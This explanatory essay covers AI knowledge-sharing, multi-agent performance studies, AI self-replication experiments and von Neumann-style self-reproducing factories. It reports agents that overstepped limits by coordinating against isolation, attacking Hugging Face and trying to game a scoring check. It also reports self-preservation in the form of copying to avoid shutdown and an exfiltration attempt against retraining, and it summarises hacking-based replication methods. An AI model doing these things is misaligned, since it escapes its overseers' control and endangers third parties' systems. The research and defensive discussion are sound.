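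Copied skills or code leave less to interpret than an explanation does. If one agent writes a program that turns scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, another agent can run it without knowing how it works. The copy works as well as the original from the first day, whereas an apprentice carpenter needs years of practice after hearing the explanation. But the two systems must be similar enough for the copy to work. Control software tuned on one warehouse arm may fail on another with a worn gripper.

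In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's output. The teacher answers many questions, and a training program adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. This is closer to human teaching than sending a file is, since the student learns only from the examples it gets and can pick up the teacher's mistakes. It takes much longer, but it works between models of different designs. The student can improve on the teacher if the examples are better than the teacher's usual work. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. It searched through possible moves, trained its network on the results, then searched again with better first guesses.

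Copying weights is exact. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and the copy has every ability of the original. People can't pass on skills this way, so each child has to learn to read from the beginning. However, the new weights replace whatever the receiver had learned. If one arm has learned to handle soft bags and another has learned to handle sheets of glass, copying the first arm's weights to the second erases the second arm's skill with glass.

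Machines of the same design can avoid this by pooling what they learn. Each machine calculates how its own experience would change the weights, a central program averages the changes, and every machine applies the average. The machines can also train on one another's recordings, but *From AGI to ASI* warns that a machine sometimes can't learn enough from watching another's decisions. For example, an arm might grip some bags gently because a sensor shows they are fragile. If the recording leaves out the sensor's readings, an arm that learns from it can't tell which bags need the gentle grip.

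### A hundred machines and a thousand fixes

A simple example shows how much sharing can add. Suppose there are 1,000 possible fixes for a type of machine, and each of 100 machines finds one at random every day. After ten days, a machine that works alone has about 10 fixes. The group has made 1,000 finds, but many are duplicates. The chance that all 1,000 finds missed a particular fix is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so if the machines share everything, each can use about 632 different fixes. A machine working alone would need almost three years to find that many.

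Duplicates become more common as the unknown fixes run out. The group finds about 95 different fixes on the first day but only about 35 new ones on the eleventh. If the machines could search for particular fixes and agreed in advance who would look for which, they would find all 1,000 in ten days. That would take more coordination than announcing each discovery.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If 1% of the fixes were harmful, a lone machine would have about a one in ten chance of picking one up in ten days, while each machine in the sharing group would have about a six in ten chance. The group could reduce this risk by having one machine test each fix before the others adopt it.

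Sharing fixes contributes to recursive improvement only if some of the fixes improve the search itself, or if the group uses the time it saves to develop a better search.

### Can division of labour drive recursive improvement?

*From AGI to ASI* argues that a group of agents can improve itself recursively, and calls the process cooperative recursive self-improvement. When agents specialise, the group needs fewer resources for the same work. It can use the saved resources to add more agents, and the larger group can support specialities that were not worthwhile before, which save more resources. As a human example, the paper says Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every earlier scientific text.

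How far this goes depends on whether the savings shrink with each round. Suppose specialisation reduces the work per task by a fifth, so that 80 agents can do what 100 did before and the group's capacity rises to 1.25 times the original. If each further round saves another fifth, capacity nearly doubles after three rounds and keeps growing. If each round's percentage saving is half the previous one (20%, 10%, 5% and so on), capacity levels off at a little over one and a half times the original. The savings must also exceed the extra work of coordinating a larger group.

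The paper does not claim that AI systems have reached this point. It notes that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, as when developers give the same model different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. It leaves open whether cooperative recursion will play a major role. One reason for doubt is that people specialise partly because nobody has time to learn every trade, whereas a machine can acquire a skill by copying it. Specialised models might still be worthwhile if they were smaller and cheaper to run.

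*From AGI to ASI* also suggests that machines may need less hierarchy than people, since an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every worker. In experiments so far, however, coordination has taken a lot of resources.

### When do groups of agents beat a single agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised group, one agent assigned the work and checked it. The agents in a decentralised group debated as equals, and a hybrid group combined central control with some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

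| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best group, relative to single agent | Worst group, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and kinds of group, the groups averaged 0.3% worse than the single agent. They did best at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks, a single agent made a wall in three steps. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that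 every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all six benchmarks, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44.

Groups tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it, but predicted success rates much less accurately. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. The AI models tested are also at least a year old, so the 45% threshold may not apply to current ones.

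Groups whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent groups made 4.6% more. Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised groups 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how much more often the groups failed. The paper also compares the shares of failed tasks, which increased only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

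As with harness evolution, a group's apparent gain can come from extra attempts. A fairer comparison with a group of five lets a single agent answer five times and takes its most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 53 of 123 comparisons where a group had beaten a single answer, its advantage disappeared against repeated answers. On average, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given repeated answers or a similar budget.

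One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows that the apparent gain from debate came from combining several answers, and that the discussion itself made the result worse. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote on the answers five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, but after they debated, the result was right only 71.5% of the time.

Discussion can do this because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, a the chance that a wrong agent switches to it, and b the chance that a right agent abandons it. After one round, the share of right agents changes by

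(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts with 60% of its agents right improves to 66%, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%. This simple model, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out, offers one explanation for why groups help less when each agent is already good at the task. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to switch however many of the others agree with it, which is unlikely to be true of real discussions.

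Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the amount of reasoning more directly by giving a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system the same number of reasoning tokens. The task was to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agent came first or was statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. The control was imperfect for Google's Gemini models, because a single agent's visible reasoning often stopped well short of its budget.

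Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason for the result. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that other agents write from it, and Y the correct answer. The messages can leave out information about the answer but cannot add any, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M. Real models use long or cluttered inputs imperfectly, so a group may still win if each agent reads only a manageable part.

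The argument does not apply to the 100 machines, because none of them has seen everything that the others have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can add information only when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one tossed coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. Agents still have to pass on their evidence and combine it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a set of four-choice questions among several agents, their debates produced fewer right answers than random guessing would.

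### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Developers organised the groups in these studies, but agents have also organised themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

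Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They shared an interest in finding a method that would work for all of them. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this search and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

Nobody had assigned the agents roles. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had joined the board. The agent that started the board gave its research notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Many recipients passed parts of their work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed shared commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some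 risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

The group also wasted a lot of effort. The coordinator noted that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, as the machines in the example do when they search at random. More seriously, an assumption spread on the board that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. Most of the board's activity in the two days before the attack went into getting around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

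METR's account has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 long transcripts. To analyse the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. These limits make the estimates of who did what less certain, but they cast little doubt on the scale of the coordination, since METR had the messages themselves.

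The incident shows that agents can divide work and pass on knowledge in groups far larger than those in the controlled studies. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, and expected communication overhead to grow faster than the size of the group. The July agents may well have had such overhead too, but nobody compared them with a single agent that used the same amount of computation. They also had unusually similar goals, so agents with conflicting tasks might not cooperate as readily. Even so, a developer cannot assume that agents will work separately just because nobody told them to work together. A safety test that examines one agent at a time could miss plans and abilities that emerge when many agents communicate.

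## Can AI programs copy themselves to other computers?

In tests, some AI programs have copied themselves to other computers that were poorly protected. It is much less certain that copies could survive on the open internet, where the computers' owners would try to remove them.

Copying a program is far easier than building a machine because a computer can duplicate the program's files exactly, and the computers already exist. A second warehouse arm would need new motors and circuits. A language model normally can't read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the weights file could copy it and start a new instance.

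Exact copies do not evolve or improve by themselves, so *Self-Replicating Language Models* examines another method, in which a model writes the code and training material for its offspring, which then learns from scratch. Most of the experiments use tiny models, with at most about 1.2 million weights, because a new model has to be trained for every generation.

### What a lasting population would need

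A lasting population of copies would need access to its own weights, suitable hardware that it could pay for or take over, and the ability to keep running when people try to stop it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent that runs on one can get a fresh copy from a public website. The weights of Claude or GPT stay on company servers, so an agent that uses one of these models over the internet would have to steal the weights before it could copy them.

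The other needs grow with the size of the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, runs on one data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion, needs two chips of a more powerful type, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A copy would have to earn enough to cover the rent, or run on someone else's machine without permission.

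Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size would take up 5 terabytes, about forty times as much as Qwen3.5-122B. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller model takes 16 minutes to send and the larger one 11 hours. The larger model also has to run in a data centre, where its developer can monitor it and shut it down more easily. A small model can run in many more places but is less capable, so the risk from self-copying depends largely on how quickly small models improve.

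### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed to be the first to find AI systems that could replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves, then left them alone. The agent that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one that used Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10. The researchers warned that such systems could take over more devices, form "an AI species" and collude against people.

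The experiment was much more modest. In the main trials, each agent made its copy on the computer it was already running on. It started in the folder containing its files, could run commands freely, and had enough chips to run two systems. The job was mostly to copy files, start two programs and fix errors, which system administrators do routinely. Ten trials are also very few, so a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Some failures showed how little the agents understood. One agent shut down the server that ran its own model because it suspected a conflict with the copy, and this ended its run.

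Pan and colleagues also reported that an agent had avoided shutdown by copying itself. But they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate first. The agent could carry out the order, but the test does not show whether it would have tried to copy itself without being told to.

In a follow-up covering more systems, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 could replicate themselves, including one whose model had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The success rate was 10% for a model of that size and 70% for one with 123 billion weights. This time, some agents copied themselves without explicit instructions after encountering information, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. The definition of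 success still assumed that the agent had access to the target computer.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025. It divides replication into 20 families of tasks, which cover how an agent would obtain weights and computing power, install itself and keep running. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

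The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks performance on 11 of these tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and staying in place.

The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A 60% score on separate tasks can therefore mean a much lower chance of replication. An agent with one attempt at each of four steps, and a 60% chance of completing each, would finish all four only 13% of the time.

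### Tests of the whole process in 2026

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a test server and set up a working AI system there. The agents knew which server to attack but had to find its one weakness, which was deliberate and easy to exploit. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model behind the agent | Model it installed | Successes in all runs | Success rate without refusals |
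|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 59 | 33% |

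The last column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, especially for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them to stop refusing. But it makes a large difference to some results, such as those for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 62% of its runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, which means its 81% success rate is also not strictly a rate of self-replication. Each success produced a system that was less capable than Claude and would be less likely to make another copy. The Qwen agents did copy themselves, and the 27-billion-weight model did so more often than an older model more than four times its size.

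Self-replication also requires that a copy can make further copies. When Air and colleagues gave successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B a new target, 9% succeeded, and 6% of the next generation did. Multiplying these two rates by the success rate for the first copies gives about a one in a thousand chance that a chain would complete all three steps with a single attempt at each. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain. Given a single instruction and no further human help, it spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

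All these targets had the expensive chips that a large model needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether small models could use household devices instead. They split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. In another test, a model with 9 billion weights worked out how to run an AI model on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

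They also tested spreading in a simulated network of eight machines. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

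In one experiment, exact copies of small models improved because earlier copies left notes for later ones. Success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, but each new copy started with more information. This is self-improvement through shared files, although the copies did not get better at learning.

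Outside experts doubted that the study supports its warning. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the researchers had started the programs themselves, ordered them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, objected to the term "self-replicating" because a model divided among many devices does not put a full copy of itself on each one, unlike a traditional computer worm. He expects a real version to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. That would still be a threat, but it would give defenders something central to look for.

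### Would a program try to copy itself?

In nearly all these tests, the agents copied themselves because someone told them to. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but other researchers have produced them by putting models under pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were struggling to keep a service running. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

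*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another such test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service an agent is responsible for. More copies would help the agent do its job, so it could replicate without any wish to survive. A criminal could also order an agent to copy itself, and with an open-weight model no company could block the order.

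### Could the copies persist?

METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise it as the threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers imagine that a population of such agents might run slowly on insecure devices, break into data centres, or scam people for computing credits.

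An AI program that copies itself might be hard to shut down because there would be no single machine to switch off. Each complete copy can run without the others, and the copies may be in countries whose authorities do not cooperate. Air and colleagues add that replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need 12 attempts to average more than one new copy, which would take half a day even at an hour per attempt. On these figures, a fairly weak model could spread if it found enough targets as easy as the ones in the tests.

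That condition is the main weakness of the argument. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the greatest obstacle, since few machines on the internet have the right chips and fewer still are easy to break into. Their test servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and stored login details in places where real servers rarely do. Palisade's public simulator, in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, leaves out these obstacles. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator assumes unlimited targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

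In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would attract attention. Companies that train or run AI models routinely move files of that size, so his objection applies less to them. The ten-day figure may also be too pessimistic, because a copy running on costly chips takes them away from the owner's work. A copy that rents its computers legally avoids this problem, but the provider can close its account.

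Small models on household devices would be harder to notice, since few people monitor what those devices are doing. But Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. If it doubled every four days, defenders could stop its growth by removing about 16% of the copies each day. To help remove them, internet providers can notify customers whose devices are infected and limit their access to a short list of safe sites. This worked well against Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. According to Engadget, Anthropic recommends the same approach, along with rules like Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords. These measures could keep a population small, but eliminating it would be much harder, because a few surviving copies could multiply again.

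### Copies need computers

A population of self-copying programs would use up computers without making new ones. In 2025 Cybernews reported on Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. If each copy of a model needed 15 such devices, as Gemma 4 did, the network would have room for about 120,000 copies. A single copy that doubled every four days would fill the network in a little over two months. After that, the population could grow only by finding other computers, using smaller models, or waiting for people to make and connect more devices.

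## Can machines build copies of themselves from local materials?

No machine has yet built a working copy of itself from raw materials. Von Neumann showed that machine reproduction is logically possible, and engineers have designed factories that could, in theory, make most of their own parts. But the replicators people have built all start with complicated parts, such as motors, robot modules or living cells. Machines that could turn soil or scrap into more machines could keep multiplying as long as they had material and energy, unlike programs, which need computers that people have made.

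### Von Neumann's design

A common objection to self-copying machines is that they lead to an infinite regress. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, discusses this and several other arguments that machines cannot reproduce.

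Von Neumann avoided the regress with a machine in four parts. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, set them out as follows:

- A, a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- B, a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- C, a controller, which switches on the constructor and the copier in turn
- φ(A + B + C), a description of how to build the constructor, the copier and the controller

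The controller starts the copier, which makes a copy of the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds another constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the copied description to the new machine and releases it, so there are now two machines of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy, so the description never has to describe itself. If the warehouse arm worked in a workshop with a photocopier and a set of drawings, the drawings would have to show the arm, the tools and the photocopier. They would not have to show themselves, because the photocopier could copy them for the new workshop without anyone interpreting them.

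Living cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins according to genetic instructions, as the constructor does, and enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA without interpreting it. Von Neumann described his scheme in the late 1940s, before biologists knew the structure of DNA. Freitas and Merkle add that the match is incomplete because cells are more complex.

The same design can make other products. If the description also covers another machine, D, such as a solar panel, each round of reproduction produces a D as well as a copy. Later generations inherit any random change to the description of D and make the altered product. The design therefore allows inherited variation, which evolution needs, but a change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

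A machine can also reproduce without starting from a complete description of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe several schemes by the theorist Richard Laing in which machines inspect one another. In one, a machine examines a second machine and builds a duplicate of it, and then the second does the same for the first. This scheme answers the objection that a machine can't examine the part of itself that does the examining.

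Von Neumann first imagined his machine floating among loose parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. It would pick up a part, test what kind it was, and throw it back if it was the wrong kind. He ignored the question of fuel. He later turned to a more abstract model, a grid of squares in which each square has one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The grid let him describe mathematically a universal constructor, which he had previously described only informally. This constructor can build any machine whose description it is given, including itself.

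Von Neumann died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and others completed the design. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described a version that ran on a computer. But the machine exists in a grid of squares, where building means changing the squares' states. As Freitas and Gilbreath point out, every machine in the grid is essentially a device for handling information, so the proof offers little help with mining ore or casting metal.

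The proof also relies on a universal constructor, but Pesavento notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern could reproduce without being one. This makes an engineer's task easier, because a replicating factory has to make every part of itself but not every possible machine.

### Simpler offspring and better offspring

Freitas and Gilbreath also discuss the objection that machines can make only things simpler than themselves. For example, no number of cars could make the assembly line that built them.

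To explain why living things escape this limit, von Neumann proposed a threshold of complexity. Machines below it can only produce offspring simpler than themselves, while machines above it can produce offspring as complex as themselves or more so. By complexity he meant how difficult a machine's tasks were, though he thought that even counting its parts would give a similar result. He had no good estimate of the threshold, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts if the parts were as simple as girders and switches.

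The four-part design suggests why there might be such a threshold. A machine with instructions built into its body generally has to be more complicated to make a more complicated product, while a machine that can follow any description only needs a longer description. But von Neumann accepted that a description is about as complex as the thing it describes, so following one does not create complexity from nothing. A line of machines can become more complex only if its descriptions change, by mutation or by design.

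*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, but that entities whose rank meets a certain threshold can avoid this decline. The result supports von Neumann's intuition within a formal model, but it does not specify how many parts a real factory would need.

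Simple copying may happen well below von Neumann's threshold. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that he considered self-replication trivial in itself, because even crystals do it without growing more complex. He was looking for the conditions that would let machines inherit variations and evolve. A robot that assembles a duplicate of itself from a few modules may therefore be more like a crystal than an organism.

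Von Neumann largely left open whether a line of machines could keep getting better. The logician John Myhill answered a narrow version of the question. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) summarises his result as showing that there can be an endless series of machines M₀, M₁, M₂, ... in which each machine builds a successor that can prove more theorems than it can.

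Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives one way to build such a series. For any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic (above a certain basic strength), there are true statements that the rules cannot prove. A program can work out one of these statements from the rules. A parent machine can therefore build a child with the same rules plus the missing statement as an assumption. The child can prove everything its parent can and at least one more statement. The child can then build its own child in the same way.

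Myhill's result shows that offspring can surpass their parents without an outside designer, which contradicts the idea that machines can only degenerate. But a machine that proves more theorems isn't necessarily faster, more useful or better at designing machines. Every parent in the series built from Gödel's theorem also improves its child by the same method, so this is self-improvement without recursion, as with the warehouse arm whose learning program never changes. The proof also sets no limits on time, energy or materials, so a machine that takes a thousand years to build a slightly better successor would satisfy it.

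### Replicators that people have built

Von Neumann warned that the choice of parts could make the problem of self-replication trivial. The NASA team imagined a robot that reproduces just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Whoever built the second robot did nearly all the work. Freitas and Gilbreath find a milder form of the same weakness in von Neumann's own floating machine, because its surroundings supply exactly the parts it needs. A physical replicator is therefore more impressive when it starts from simpler parts.

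Cornell University's self-reproducing cubes are close to the fuse example. Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson described them in *Nature* in 2005. Each cube was 10 cm wide and cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel, with electromagnets on its faces to hold other cubes. In about two and a half minutes, a tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes from fixed points and stacked them into a second tower, which helped with its own construction. People put new cubes at the pick-up points, and the table supplied electricity. Each cube already contained a motor, electronics and a copy of the instructions, so the robot had to assemble only four very complicated parts. Hein and Baxter note that robotic replicators in general have used prefabricated parts.

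Xenobots are clusters of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim in a dish. In 2021 researchers at the University of Vermont, Tufts University and Harvard University reported that xenobots could push loose stem cells into piles, and that large enough piles grew into new swimming clusters within days. The process usually stopped quickly. An AI program that searched for better shapes found a C shape, and clusters of that shape kept the process going for up to four generations.

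People supplied the xenobots with living frog cells, which are much more sophisticated than any robot module. The cells stuck together, grew the hairs they swam with and ran their own chemistry, while the xenobots only swept them into heaps. Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that biologists have tried for seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, without success. Xenobots don't bring that goal any closer, because their builders start with cells that are already alive.

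RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, took the opposite approach to the cubes, which could assemble parts but not make them. Its 3D printers make plastic parts for more 3D printers. An early model could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, then assemble each printer by hand.

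Ordinary machine shops came even closer to making all their own parts, long before computers. About a dozen kinds of machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, can together make nearly all of one another's parts. But people direct the cutting, assemble the parts and supply steel from outside. A factory that reproduced from local materials would have to do all of this itself.

### NASA's lunar factory

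In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at Santa Clara University studied whether a factory could build a copy of itself from local materials on the Moon, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. A spacecraft would deliver a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Over the first year, robots would unpack it into a disc-shaped factory about 120 metres across, which would then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe eight subsystems of the factory.

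| Subsystem | What it does |
|---|---|
| Transponder network | Lets mobile robots fix their position |
| Paving robots | Melt levelled soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil, and tow other machines |
| Chemical processing | Separates the soil into useful elements and compounds |
| Fabrication | Casts parts from metal or basalt, finishes them with lasers, and makes electronics |
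| Assembly | Stores parts, fits them together and inspects the result |
| Computer | Schedules and coordinates the work |
| Solar canopy | Covers the factory with a roof of solar cells to power it |

The factory could make a complete second seed for another site or grow where it was. In von Neumann's terms, the fabrication and assembly sectors are the constructor, and the computer holds the description and controls its use. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a full description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was an enormous amount of data in 1980, but it now fits on a cheap memory stick.

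The team started by assuming the mass and the replication time. It chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. It chose one year as a trial value and found that its estimates for the subsystems were consistent with it, but those estimates were very loose. The estimated power requirement, for example, ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude, which seems fair. The study makes a replicating factory look possible, but it is weak evidence that one could copy itself in a year.

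The design also allowed people to help run the factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one version in which workers on Earth control the machinery directly, so the factory reproduces its material parts but gets much of its information from outside. In another, the computer on the Moon handles routine work under human supervision. The team recommended that NASA begin at once with a small laboratory demonstration and work towards a lunar factory early in the following century, but NASA never built the factory.

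### Material closure

Whether a factory can copy itself depends above all on its material closure, the share of its own parts that it can make from local materials, usually measured by mass. Freitas and Zachary cite estimates from earlier studies of manufacturing in space that 90% to 96% closure is attainable. They call the remaining parts "vitamin parts" because a factory needs them in small amounts but can't make them. Those studies were of factories that were not meant to copy themselves, so the range may be too optimistic for one that has to make all its own tools.

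Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 95% closure. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of imports. To grow from one factory to 1,024, the population has to build 1,023 copies, which takes

1,023 × 5 = 5,115 tonnes of imports.

The factories would make the other 97,185 tonnes themselves, so each imported tonne would yield 20 tonnes of factory. But half of the imports would go into the final doubling, from 512 factories to 1,024. If rockets could deliver only 50 tonnes a year, the whole population could add only ten factories a year, however fast each one worked. Raising closure to 99% would cut total imports to 1,023 tonnes, and the factories would need no imports only if closure reached 100%.

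Besides making its own parts, a self-replicating factory needs energy closure, meaning that it produces enough power, in the right form, to build its copy. It also needs information closure, meaning that it can direct all the work itself. A factory on the Moon that receives metal by rocket or instructions from a control room on Earth still depends on outside help, though instructions are much cheaper to send.

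Closing the gap in parts is harder than it sounds, because each new part may need a new machine, which has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary give a simple condition for when this chain ends. If each part requires, on average, k further parts that the factory doesn't already make, and the original design has n parts, the complete list has

n + nk + nk² + ... = n/(1 − k)

parts, provided that k is less than 1. With 1,000 original parts and k = 0.5, the list ends at 2,000. With k = 0.9 it ends at 10,000, and with k = 1 it never ends. A designer can lower k by using the same few kinds of motor, beam and screw everywhere, so that new machines seldom need new parts.

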